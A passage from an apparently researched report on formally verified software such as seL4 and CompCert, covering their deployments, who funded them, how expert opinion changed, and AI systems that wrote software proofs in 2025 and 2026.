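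MTU qualified CompCert in 2017. In the worst case, CompCert's code used about 28% less processor time and about 40% less of one kind of working memory than the old compiler's. MTU had kept optimisation off in the old compiler for safety reasons, so these savings reflect the benefit of optimisation rather than an advantage over other optimising compilers. AbsInt also reports shorter development time and lower costs but gives no amounts.

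Aviation took longer, with approval coming eighteen years after the compiler's first public release. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced approval for a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional propeller aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical aircraft software could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler, which means they may reduce or skip some of the checks that regulators require. For example, a proof about the source code can replace certain tests of the compiled program. The CompCert project's announcement calls the qualification "a huge effort". Neither announcement gives the number of aircraft flying with CompCert-compiled software.

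Other uses of CompCert are harder to judge. AbsInt reports that Airbus is deploying it in undisclosed projects in Toulouse. The Technical University of Munich uses it to develop flight-control algorithms, and a German research project used it for a system that warns pilots of high ground.

CompCert has found customers among companies for which a proof replaces an existing expense. MTU and aircraft makers must produce evidence about the compiled program, and many of them had given up optimisation to get it. Most software companies don't produce such evidence and haven't given up optimisation. For them, CompCert would mean slower programs and protection against a kind of error they rarely notice.

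### Who uses seL4

seL4 has been open source since July 2014, so companies can use it without telling anyone. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* describes six examples and notes that many others cannot be public. It labels three as commercial products. One is a voice system from the company MEP, which air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. The other two, Kry10's operating system and a design tool from DornerWorks, are products for building further systems. Of the remaining three examples, one is still in development and two are demonstrations from HACMS.

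The largest known use of seL4 is in cars. Qu (2024), in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles*, reports that the Chinese carmaker NIO began mass production of the ONVO L60 in September 2024 with an seL4-based operating system that controls the vehicle's body functions. CnEVPost's *Nio sub-brand Onvo reaches 100,000th car production milestone* counts 68,707 L60s delivered by the end of September 2025. This is consistent with the carmaker's own figure of 58,599 ONVO cars two months earlier, just before the brand's second model went on sale (NIO, 2025).

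Qu also mentions more than 600,000 vehicles, but that figure covers SkyOS, NIO's whole family of vehicle software, most of which is not seL4. Qu doesn't specify which version of the kernel the L60 uses, so it may be one without a proof. Safety certification of the core services was still a future plan in October 2024.

Governments are the other main users. Trustworthy Systems worked with Australia's defence research agency on a device that shows information from networks of different secrecy levels on one screen. Its task is close to the problem that started research on verified kernels in the 1970s. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016 and planned to describe several deployments at the kernel's annual conference in September 2026.

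The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), which summarises the talks at that conference, includes many more projects, but most are at an earlier stage. Together with the uses already described, they look like this:

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| CompCert in MTU's generator controls | Qualified in 2017 |
| CompCert for the ATR 42 and 72 computer | Qualified in early 2026; number of aircraft unknown |
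| seL4 in the ONVO L60 | Shipped, with 68,707 cars by September 2025 |
| seL4 in MEP's voice system | Commercial product |
| seL4 at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Deployed, with few public details |
| seL4 in ABB's control systems for energy and transport | Evaluation |
| seL4 in satellite software from US military researchers | Research, with tools for moving old software across |
| seL4 in US Army ground vehicles | Proof of concept |
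| seL4 in the Throwbot 3, a small robot that police and soldiers throw | Demonstration |
| seL4 in Neutrality's cloud servers | In development |

### Why ordinary computers kept unverified kernels

seL4 lacks most of what people expect from an operating system. NIO started with two or three people in 2021 and had about 40 by 2024. According to Qu, they had to write services for memory, files, devices and networks, then add part of the standard Unix interface so that existing programs would run, as well as tools for monitoring and logging. They also had trouble finding developers who knew microkernels. If the team averaged 20 people from 2022 to 2024, this took about 40 person-years, nearly twice as much as designing and verifying seL4 itself. And NIO needed only enough for one kind of car. Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025) describes a firewall built on the group's own seL4-based operating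 system, which in November 2025 still had "very limited functionality".

Drivers are a larger obstacle. A general-purpose system has to work with thousands of devices, and in 2026 researchers were still verifying drivers one at a time. The company Galois verified an existing driver for a single network device, and had to model the hardware from a manufacturer's data sheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warns that such documents are often wrong or incomplete. Murphy's group instead derives the device's specification from the hardware design, but most manufacturers keep their designs secret.

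The kernel also fits desktop computers and servers poorly. The version in which several cores share one kernel has no proof, and tests at UNSW Sydney found that its locking can add about 50% to the time critical operations take. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality explains that seL4's startup code does not suit modern servers, which start up differently and whose memory layout is known only once they are running. Developers can avoid the shortage of drivers and applications by running Linux or Windows in a virtual machine on seL4, and UNSW researchers planned to show a working Windows desktop at the 2026 conference. But seL4 protects only what is outside the virtual machine, so someone who keeps email, documents and a browser together in a Windows virtual machine still depends on Windows to protect them from each other.

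Customers have also shown little willingness to pay for a proof. More than 275 million cars contain QNX, a commercial microkernel with no comparable proof, so carmakers don't object to microkernels themselves. That is about 4,000 times the number of L60s. When Klein and colleagues did their analysis, QNX also guaranteed a faster response to interrupts, within 41 microseconds against 481 for seL4. They thought seL4 could reach about 60 if they dropped the requirement to verify it, so most of the gap came from that requirement.

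Regulation has not created the demand either. The organisers of a panel at the 2026 conference describe a deadlock in which companies will not invest in the technology without a market, the market will not grow unless authorities require proofs, and authorities will not require them until the technology matures. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies fully from December 2027, but June Andronick of Proofcraft reports that the draft standard for operating systems under the Act did not mention formal verification. The maker of a verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors, so the proof would have been an additional expense. The drafters have since accepted Andronick's proposals to include proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but have not yet finished the standard.

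Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 blames the field for most of the remaining obstacles, citing exaggerated promises, tools that are painful to use, and researchers who stay in the laboratory instead of supporting customers. Kry10 sells a system based on seL4, so Dehnel-Wild has an interest in calling these problems fixable. AI is already making proofs cheaper, which helps with some of the problems. But cheaper proofs will not provide the missing drivers and applications, or give a buyer who is content with QNX a reason to switch.

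## Who paid: NICTA, Inria and DARPA

Few customers were willing to pay for proofs, so governments financed most of the work on seL4 and CompCert. The Australian government set up NICTA, a research centre that kept one team working on the seL4 kernel for years. The French government paid researchers at Inria permanent salaries and largely let them choose their own problems. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set deadlines, hired attackers to check the results, and relied on tools that others had already paid for.

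### NICTA's five years on one kernel

Australia founded NICTA around 2003, with money from the federal communications department and the Australian Research Council. In *Operating System Verification for Real Use*, a July 2008 talk, Heiser describes a one-year pilot that led to a three-year main project. The pilot tested whether kernel programmers and proof experts could work together, and gave the team an idea of how much effort the whole proof would take. The team needed at least one person who understood both subjects. Heiser advised anyone without such a person to take a first-rate systems programmer with a talent for mathematics and have Klein train them for a year.

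The verification team grew to as many as ten people in two cities, alongside a smaller group that designed the kernel. Heiser put the cost of both groups up to December 2008 at 4 to 5 million Australian dollars. The aim was to prove the code correct while keeping performance within 10% of the fast kernels that seL4 descended from. In 2008 success was far from certain, and Heiser told the audience that some careers were "on the line". The team just about met the performance target for message speed.

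NICTA could measure progress before the proofs were complete. By July 2008 the team had finished the first refinement proof, which ran to about 100,000 lines, and had made 109 corrections to the prototype and 132 to the abstract specification. Heiser expected the proof of the C code that December, but it came seven months late.

The result that mattered most to customers came last. *Simulation Modeling of a Large-Scale Formal Verification Process*, by Zhang, Klein and colleagues, dates the start of work to November 2004 and explains that the programmers waited to write the C code until the team had proved most of the design. This saved labour because the second proof reused invariants from the first, which would still have been changing if the second had started earlier.

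In *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, Andronick (2019) attributes the group's success to having kernel and proof experts in one team, ideally on the same floor. Someone working on a proof could walk over and ask whether a change that made the proof easier would slow the kernel down. This is an insider's view, but the size of the proof supports it. In *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, Bourke, Daum and colleagues count 22,000 lemmas in the seL4 proofs and say nobody can understand every detail of a proof that large. They recommend a mentor for every new member, even an expert, so a funder that lets such a team go cannot expect to replace it quickly.

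### CSIRO ends its support

The government later stopped funding NICTA and merged it into CSIRO, the national science agency, as part of a division called Data61. Trustworthy Systems dates the merger to mid-2015, but Gernot Heiser, who founded the group, dates it to July 2016.

In *A Story of Betrayal* (2022), on the blog microkerneldude, Heiser gives a detailed and openly partisan account of what followed. The group's HACMS money was due to run out in early 2017. The group had saved enough to keep its staff until new contracts arrived, but CSIRO took the savings. Many of the staff were paid from outside grants and so had temporary contracts, which made them the easiest to let go. The core seL4 team lost more than a quarter of its people in about a year. In April 2017 a director one step below the head of DARPA wrote to Data61's managers asking them not to cut off the group.

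New projects brought some relief that year, but the cuts resumed in 2020. According to Heiser, CSIRO accepted a US Air Force grant for the work on timing leaks and then returned it. In April 2021 Andronick, Klein and their colleague Rafal Kolanski left to found Proofcraft. The next month CSIRO announced that it would close the group, which had by then lost half its staff.

A CSIRO spokesperson told iTnews (*Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*) that this was a mature area of technology with good support elsewhere. CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, also told an Australian Senate committee in June 2021 that it was difficult to build an Australian industry on open-source software, and that CSIRO's priority was now artificial intelligence (quoted in Heiser, *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!*, 2021). Marshall regretted that an early version had gone into two billion mobile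 devices for a single fee. That was an older, unverified kernel sold by the group's spin-off company, Open Kernel Labs.

Heiser replied that the Australian Army already used seL4 every day, in secure communication devices from the Canberra company Penten. The claim of maturity was wrong. Heiser's ironically titled *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021) listed missing work, including proofs for mixed-criticality systems, for multicore processors and against timing leaks. The mixed-criticality proofs took until 2026, and the other two are still unfinished.

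CSIRO was more accurate about outside support. UNSW Sydney offered six months of funding less than two weeks after CSIRO confirmed its decision, as iTnews reported in *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. The group moved back to the university that July. The kernel already had its own organization, the seL4 Foundation, which CSIRO, UNSW and four companies had founded under the Linux Foundation in April 2020. Its first board included John Launchbury, who had managed HACMS for DARPA, according to CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*.

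UNSW's *seL4 Summit gathers the global seL4 ecosystem* (2022) notes that Proofcraft took an office beside the UNSW group. The proof experts and kernel designers could therefore still walk over to one another, although they no longer had the same employer.

### Inria's permanent posts

CompCert began around 2003 at a conference reception, where Emmanuel Ledinot of the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation complained to Leroy about C compilers. Regulators expected Dassault to show that its compiler introduced no errors, which was very hard because Dassault could not see how the compiler worked. Ledinot suggested that a formal proof might help.

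Leroy recalls in People of Programming Languages' *Interview with Xavier Leroy* that about a year later he had some free time and tried to verify one simple optimisation in Coq. It went well, so he moved on to verifying a complete back end, which took about 20,000 lines of Coq and led to his first paper on the subject in 2006. Inria's *Grants and contracts* lists a French state grant for CompCert from 2005 to 2008, so the project received its own public funding after Leroy's small test had succeeded.

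Most of the work Inria had paid for came before the two years between the first experiment and the first paper. Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand began the first version of Coq in 1984, in Caml, a programming language designed at Inria. After Leroy returned from Stanford to a permanent post in France, he and his colleagues developed OCaml, the successor to Caml. CompCert needed Coq to check its proof and OCaml to turn the result into a working program. Caml had also brought Leroy and Ledinot together, since Dassault used it for some internal tools.

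In 1984 nobody at Inria could have justified Coq by promising a C compiler for aircraft. A permanent post let researchers work on such tools without that promise. Leroy mentions no interim targets, and the main evidence of progress was a series of papers that other academics admired. Industry was slower to respond, and in 2018 Leroy still described its interest as "not that much yet".

He also mentions no funding crisis like the one at CSIRO. This model carried a different risk, because the project depended on a few people choosing to pursue it. Leroy could have spent that free time on something else without missing any deadline set by a manager.

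Researchers with permanent posts also have little reason to spend years answering customers' questions or preparing documents for regulators. Inria passed that work to AbsInt, a company founded in 1998 by a professor at Saarland University and five students. AbsInt already had suitable customers. According to its company history, its timing tool, aiT, analysed flight-control software for the Airbus A380 in 2004, and in 2009 the company began selling Astrée, another product of French public research.

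Inria agreed the CompCert licence in 2014, and AbsInt (2015) announced the commercial launch the following September, promising support, maintenance and further development. AbsInt also did the work that led to the 2026 aircraft qualification, with guidance from Airbus. The licence therefore let CompCert reach regulated industries without its inventors having to run a company.

### DARPA's deadlines

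DARPA funded HACMS because the computers inside military vehicles and weapons were becoming easier to attack. They had once been fairly safe because few people understood them and they had no network connections, but manufacturers were using more standard software and connecting more equipment. DARPA wanted evidence that formal methods could make real vehicles harder to attack, and gave the program less than five years to produce it.

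The red team's repeated attacks gave DARPA a more direct measure of security than lines of proof or published papers. DARPA could set such a short deadline because many of the tools already existed. According to a DARPA brochure, Isabelle and Coq, along with faster processors and better automation, had made formal methods practical. HACMS also used seL4, which had already taken years of work in Australia. The programme is good evidence that a deadline can turn existing tools into a working demonstration, but not that a deadline would have produced the tools.

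The deadline also put the seL4 group's jobs at risk. Some follow-on projects brought in more money after HACMS ended, but the group still expected a gap before its next large contracts and depended on CSIRO to keep its staff until then. DARPA did try to preserve the work it had funded. Andronick reports that it used small-business grants to encourage companies to build on seL4. It also started further programmes, including CASE, which involved the seL4 group and aimed to extend the HACMS methods to larger systems, and SafeDocs, which developed verified programs for reading documents from untrusted sources.

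Researchers in PROVERS, a later programme, are developing tools to help ordinary engineers design software that is easy to verify and to reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change. Repairing proofs was among the most laborious parts of seL4, so making it easier could matter more than another successful demonstration.

DARPA also wants the armed services to adopt its existing tools. In June 2025 it announced that the Air Force would use some of them on the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone made by General Atomics, as part of the Resilient Software Systems Capstone. DARPA and the services jointly fund the Capstone's projects, which each last about 24 months. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), the projects will assess how resilient the software becomes and how much money, time and expertise the tools require. Testing a software upgrade for an older weapon system often takes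 12 to 18 months, and DARPA hopes to shorten this by doing some checks earlier.

The Air Force chose the MQ-9 because the technical and cultural obstacles were lower there, so success would be weak evidence about harder cases. The project also departs from a lesson of HACMS by working on existing code. DARPA's brochure attributes part of the earlier progress to a decision to stop verifying existing software and to develop code and proof together. The MQ-9 tools build models of the existing code's behaviour and check the models for safety and stability, which may amount to much less than a proof of functional correctness.

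### How long each funder waited

| Project | Work began | First major result | First documented regular use or approval for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | November 2004 | Proof of the C code, after almost 5 years | Australian Army devices, by 2021 |
| CompCert | About 2004 | Proof of the back end, after about 2 years | MTU's generator controls, qualified in 2017 |
| HACMS | August 2012 | Quadcopter withstands the red team, after about 18 months | None documented for the rebuilt aircraft |

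The first results took no longer than an ordinary research grant might last. Regular use took well over a decade in the two cases where it is documented, although Penten's devices may have entered service some time before Heiser mentioned them. Neither seL4 nor CompCert could have reached regular use on its first grant. Inria and then AbsInt supported CompCert between its first results and regular use, while seL4 depended on a series of employers and short contracts.

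This comparison depends heavily on the starting dates. Inria waited 22 years for the CompCert paper if we count from the first version of Coq.

### Who pays for seL4 proofs in 2026

Proofcraft's *News* (2026) names a sponsor for each of three current lines of work:

- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported the confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM processors, which Proofcraft finished in August.
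- Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency that funds cybersecurity research, supports the proofs for the static multikernel. Proofcraft shares this project with Kry10.
- DARPA is paying through PROVERS to extend the mixed-criticality proof to 64-bit ARM.

All three are foreign government bodies concerned with security. Carmakers would benefit from the mixed-criticality proof, but Proofcraft names no carmaker as a sponsor.

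Having several sponsors protects the work from a repeat of 2021, because no single agency can now end all of it. However, each sponsor is paying to extend an existing proof, whereas NICTA originally paid a team for years before anyone knew whether the proof was possible. Work that no sponsor has ordered also has to wait. In 2021 Heiser listed a formal method for proving that whole systems meet their deadlines as a major unfunded research problem.

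### The missing failures

NICTA and Inria are well known because their projects worked. The seL4 team's own paper, *Large-scale formal verification in practice* (Andronick, Jeffery and colleagues), calls the project "a rare success". Estimating how often patient funding works would require information on every team that received it, including those that closed without publishing much.

The older PSOS project lasted ten years by Heiser's dates, twice as long as NICTA needed for seL4, but ended without a proof of any implementation. The extra years could not make up for the weak proof tools then available.

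Verisoft, a German project from the same period as seL4, tried to verify a whole computer system rather than a kernel or a compiler alone. Bourke and colleagues report that it published about 500,000 lines of Isabelle, compared with 390,000 for seL4 and 100,000 for CompCert at the time. Verisoft is harder to judge than the other two because its costs and later uses are much less well documented. This evidence doesn't justify calling it a failure, but estimates of what such funding usually achieves should still include it.

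Timing also affected which projects count as successes. If the staff cuts of 2016 had come in 2008, NICTA would have had a verified design but unverified C code, which is roughly what the Orange Book required in 1983.

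## How the flagship proofs changed expert opinion

In 1979 three respected computer scientists argued that nobody would ever usefully verify a real program. Prize committees now credit seL4 and CompCert with proving such doubters wrong. Measuring the change in opinion would have required asking the same experts the same questions before and after the proofs, for example in 2005 and 2015. The field's large opinion survey dates from 2020 and had no earlier round, so the evidence is indirect: what the doubters wrote, how funders explained their decisions, and which later projects built on the earlier ones.

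### The case against program proofs

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins by describing how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate it, generalise it and use it. This process usually exposes errors. For example, a proof of the four colour theorem published in 1879 stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

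"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that program proofs would never get the scrutiny that mathematicians give each other's proofs, because program proofs are long and shallow and nobody would want to read one. It described a hypothetical programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED", which the programmer can only take on faith.

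The paper reached people well outside research. Pomerantz (1979), a manager in business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* that it was the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since 1973, and that its practical value was to explain why he should not look for proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who also wrote to the journal, was less impressed. In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor*, he grants that the paper made excellent observations, but objects that it offered a choice between engineering with no verification at all and a hopelessly naive kind of verification, which he admits had quite a few supporters.

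### What the later proofs answered

The critics were right that nobody would read the proofs, but nobody has to. A small proof checker examines every step, as one did for the four colour theorem in 2005, and people can study the checker, try to break it and rewrite it.

De Millo and colleagues also thought that no community could form around program proofs, since nobody would have a reason to look at anyone else's proof. CompCert is a good counterexample. ACM SIGPLAN, the professional body for programming-language researchers, gave it an award partly because other verification researchers had built on it, much as compiler researchers build on GCC and LLVM.

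"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued against automation by citing results about the length of formal proofs. In one simple theory, a computer able to decide every statement of up to a thousand bits would fill the observable universe, even if its parts were the size of a proton. This is true, but it concerns the hardest statements. Programmers usually have some reason to think that their code works, and a proof only has to make that reason precise. The paper imagined a verifier that needed about 67 lines of proof per line of program. The seL4 team needed about 23, for a program 29 times as long.

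The critics also predicted that the verifier would reject every new version of a real program, because anything that large made by people has faults. That fairly describes several years of work on seL4, but the team eventually fixed the faults and finished the proof.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) saw no reason to think that a proof would carry over even to a program one line different. This was partly right about maintenance. Most of the seL4 proof still holds after most changes, but the work the team spent on repairs showed that a short change can break a lot of it.

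### What the later proofs left standing

De Millo and colleagues doubted that verification methods for neat algorithms would extend to ordinary business software. They cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages made up more than half of the code in real systems, and gave the example of the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. seL4 and CompCert don't resolve this doubt, because the NICTA team chose a kernel with almost everything removed and Leroy chose a compiler for a language that already had a published standard.

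The critics also expected the specifications of real systems to be about as long as the programs. They were close in the case of seL4, whose abstract specification was more than half as long as its C code. Cryptography is a much easier case, since HACL*'s specification was only about a ninth as long as its C code.

Their most durable objection was that people's wishes are informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. Machine checking does not remove that step. Monniaux and Boulmé count CompCert's definitions of C and assembly language among its remaining risks, and the geofence violation in HACMS came from the same kind of gap between what people want and what is formally specified.

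A related but less discussed objection is that checking a program against a specification is most informative when people write the two independently. In real projects, a failure in one leads them to change the other, as when the seL4 team sometimes corrected its abstract specification. Such changes don't make the final theorem less true, but they make the agreement between program and specification weaker evidence that either describes what users need.

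### Why software became reliable without proof

Tony Hoare, who invented Hoare logic and had no wish to see verification fail, admitted in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that researchers had spent twenty years wrongly predicting that unreliability would limit the size of programs. They had based this on the one to ten errors that professional programmers left in every thousand lines. By 1996, however, telephone exchanges were running tens of millions of lines, and of several thousand deaths blamed on dependence on computers, only about ten were due to software errors.

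Hoare gave most of the credit to design reviews, severe testing and programs that check for trouble and restart. Many of the remaining errors rarely matter. Suppose each one would appear once in 5,000 years and users find 100 new ones a year. The code then contains about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 errors. Fixing 100 a year for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them, so it is cheaper to leave them alone.

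Hoare thought verification research had mattered indirectly, by giving programmers better languages and clearer ways to structure code. He also thought a gap of about twenty years between theory and practice was healthy.

seL4 and CompCert do not refute any of this, because Hoare never claimed that large proofs were impossible. The weak point in his argument is the assumption of ordinary use, which keeps to a few well-worn paths through the code. Attackers deliberately look for the other paths. According to Fisher and colleagues, about 8,000 vulnerabilities were reported in 2012, and more than 42% had publicly available attack code. An error that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years may take a skilled attacker a few weeks to find. The spread of networks therefore did more than the flagship proofs to weaken Hoare's case. For software that nobody attacks, it still looks sound. Cook,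 a blogger writing about twenty years after Hoare, observed that systems had grown far larger still and that formal methods remained uncommon.

### Prizes, laws and government advice

CompCert and seL4 won the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Software System Award in successive years. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4, an award-winning technology*, the award recognised that seL4 had "fundamentally changed the research community's perception of what formal methods can accomplish". ACM SIGPLAN credits CompCert with "dispelling the myth" that formal methods worked only on toy programs. FME (2023), a European association for formal methods, gave a prize to an early paper on CompCert's C front end and called the compiler a landmark.

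These citations show that specialists admired the projects, but they are weak evidence of what anyone believed beforehand, since a prize committee has every reason to describe its winner as a turning point. SIGPLAN has praised the tools in similar terms, crediting Coq with taking proofs to "unprecedented levels of scale and confidence" and the automatic prover Z3 with leaps in the size and difficulty of the problems researchers could solve. DARPA's Game Changer award for HACMS is even weaker evidence, because the agency was judging its own programme. The seL4 Foundation (2023) reports that DARPA's director presented the award to the three people who had managed HACMS.

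Decisions about money and law are better evidence. The managers of HACMS called seL4 and CompCert crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme, and the team that rebuilt the aircraft later led the follow-on programme, CASE. Fisher also traces a clause in a US defence act named after Senator John McCain to the success of HACMS. The clause directed the Department of Defense to study methods developed under "programs such as the HACMS program". Fisher has an interest in that account, but the wording of the clause supports it.

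The White House went further in February 2024, when its Office of the National Cyber Director published advice on secure software. Black summarises the office's case for memory-safe languages, memory-safe hardware and formal methods in *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure Software*. That September, an official from the office told a trade publication that formal methods were "mission-critical" for national security systems (Livesay, 2024, *ONCD works to promote mathematical methods for ensuring cybersecurity outcomes*). A month later, the office and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre discussed research on mathematical reasoning and AI (White House, 2024, *Readout ONCD Participates in Formal Methods Conference at the University of Cambridge*). These events show that formal methods had become respectable in government, but they do little to explain why, and much of the advice concerned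 memory-safe languages and hardware rather than proofs.

### What 130 experts thought in 2020

Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, invited 170 specialists to answer 30 questions, and 130 did. Three had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and one of those was Hoare. These were some of the answers, leaving out those with no opinion:

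| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Can people design trustworthy systems without formal methods? | Definitely or probably 38%; probably or definitely not 62% |
| How has the effect on industrial software practice turned out? | Success 3%; partial success 64%; partial failure 29%; failure 2% |
| Are formal methods ready for extensive use in industry? | Yes 27%; to a limited extent 68%; no 4% |
| Do they repay their cost? | Immediately 15%; in the medium and long term 58%; only in the long term 12%; never 2% |
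| Will they spread more widely in industry? | Definitely or probably 90%; probably not 7% |
| Who is most likely to use them? | Many mainstream engineers 42%; a few skilled experts 44%; others 14% |

The organisers chose people who had made careers in the field, so their doubts are more informative than their optimism about the future. More than a third of these specialists thought trustworthy systems were possible without formal methods, and only 3% called the effect on industry a plain success.

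When Garavel and colleagues asked experts what held back the adoption of formal methods, 72% chose engineers' lack of training and 67% chose the limits and poor upkeep of academic tools. Only 8% thought that formal methods focused on the wrong problems. The critics of 1979 had argued that verification could not work at all, whereas these experts worried mostly about skills and tools. But the critics were opponents of verification and the experts were supporters, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

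None of the survey's questions mentioned seL4, CompCert or HACMS, and it defined formal methods broadly enough to include techniques far lighter than full proofs of correctness. Eleven years after the seL4 proof, the survey's organisers commented that methods based entirely on proof had clear potential but that the success stories were "isolated".

### Whether better tools would have been enough

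A rival explanation is that computers and proof tools had become good enough by about 2005, and that someone would soon have verified a kernel and a compiler anyway. The dates support this. Leroy and the NICTA team both started in about 2004, on different continents and with different proof assistants, and the German project Verisoft was attempting something even larger in the same period. None of them could have been encouraged by the others' results, because there were none yet.

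The managers of HACMS also give evidence for this view. They gave four reasons to try formal methods again: faster hardware, better automation, more tools, and systems too complex to check in other ways. Their best figures are for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. On the same 2011 computer, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. That is a 25-fold improvement from better methods alone, although the managers round it up to "two orders of magnitude". Some of the experts in the 2020 survey also named these solvers and their extensions as the field's latest game changer.

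But SAT solvers contributed little to the main proofs of seL4 and CompCert, which people wrote largely by hand in Isabelle and Coq. Some of the better tools also came from the flagship projects. The tools of 2004 made the seL4 project possible but were not good enough to finish it, and the team spent about two-fifths of its labour on better ones.

Later projects differ in how much they owe to the flagships:

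- **CertiKOS**, a kernel verified at Yale, relies on an extended version of CompCert to compile its C code.
- **DeepSpec**, a US research collaboration that tried to connect verified components into larger systems, included CertiKOS and tools based on CompCert's definition of C.
- **CakeML**, a verified compiler for a version of the language ML, followed CompCert's example, but its developers wrote their own proofs in HOL.
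- **IronFleet**, the verified distributed system from Microsoft, depended on Z3 and used neither seL4 nor CompCert.

The flagship proofs probably made the most difference to HACMS, whose short deadlines depended on having a verified kernel at the start. They probably made much less difference to IronFleet and HACL*, whose developers relied on automatic provers that were improving anyway. Without seL4 and CompCert, someone else would likely have produced the first proofs of a kernel and a C compiler within some years, but a programme like HACMS would have had to wait for them.

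## Software proofs written by AI in 2025 and 2026

The two refinement proofs of seL4 took 11 person-years, and the need for so much labour was long a main reason so little software came with a proof. In 2026 AI agents wrote much longer proofs in weeks. This is strong evidence that a proof about a program of seL4's size no longer takes years of expert work, but it is less informative about how hard it is to decide what to prove.

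### seL4's own lemmas as a test

Because the proofs of seL4 are public, a researcher can hide the proof of one theorem, give an AI model the statement, and use Isabelle to check the model's proof attempt.

Early attempts did poorly. Selene, which used GPT-4, proved 27% of 340 theorems, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. In February 2026 they reported that their own system, AutoReal, proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%). It uses a model small enough to run locally, trained on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation. The model is given the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas, and writes the whole proof without feedback from Isabelle after each step. They left the test theorems out of the training data, but the general model they started from may already have been trained on seL4's proofs.

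*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of why general models struggled. The theorem is that swapping two capabilities never leaves a reference to an object that no longer exists. The human proof has three steps and relies on `wp`, a tactic that works backward from the condition wanted after the code runs to the condition needed before it runs. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both misused `wp` and cited lemmas that do not exist.

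He and colleagues built a system that catches such mistakes as they occur:

1. A small model, trained on seL4 proofs, suggests several next steps.
2. If Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries other tactics with the same lemmas, or similar lemmas with the same tactic.
3. Testing tools look for counterexamples to the goals that remain, and the system drops any branch where they find one.
4. The system continues from the most promising branch.
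5. If the search fails, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

This system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in its seL4 test. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourth system, which searches old proofs for places where the goals changed in a similar way and adapts the steps used there. With the same number of queries to the model, it beat Selene by up to 26 percentage points. The paper reports this as a gain of 186%, which implies a rise from about 14% to about 40%.

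| System | Theorems tested | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| Selene | 340, chosen for short proofs of one to five steps | 27% |
| FVEL | 1,077, drawn from the whole project | 8% |
| AutoReal, by Zhang and colleagues | All 660 in files that the seL4 project designates as important | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues | FVEL's benchmark | Up to 77.6% |
| PROMISE, by Ahn and colleagues | A seL4 benchmark used to compare it with Selene | Up to 26 points more than Selene |

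The percentages are not directly comparable, because the theorems differ so much in difficulty. Nearly 40% of Selene's theorems had one-line proofs. The rise from 8% to 77.6% is the closest to a fair comparison, since both figures come from FVEL's benchmark, but the later system had help from a tree search and Isabelle's own automation.

Even a score of 100% would not show that a model could have verified seL4, because in these tests someone has already stated the theorem and proved the lemmas it needs. The seL4 team had to find more than 150 invariants and revise them whenever a proof failed.

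Some tests also include theorems that may be false. In *ProofCoder*, Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 280 difficult lemmas about C programs, including parts of the Linux kernel. The agent proved 60% of them at about half the cost of the best earlier system, which proved 47%. Nobody knows how many of the lemmas are provable, so the agent may have proved more than 60% of those that are.

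### Letting an agent work on a whole proof

Models did much worse when they had to produce a proof from a fixed prompt. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* compares successive models on 20 small programming tasks. Up to April 2026, the share of tasks on which their code passed the tests was at least 75 percentage points higher than the share on which they could prove the specification.

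AI agents can prove much more when they can run the proof assistant, read its errors and try again, especially with an expert to guide them. In an early trial, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex steps but needed a human "project manager". Paraskevopoulou later used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one pass of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq. The agent wrote all 6,000 lines of the proof in 94.5 hours. Experts had needed several months to prove a similar pass, but the agent had their finished proof as a template.

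### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied such agents to 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that testing is no longer an adequate defence.

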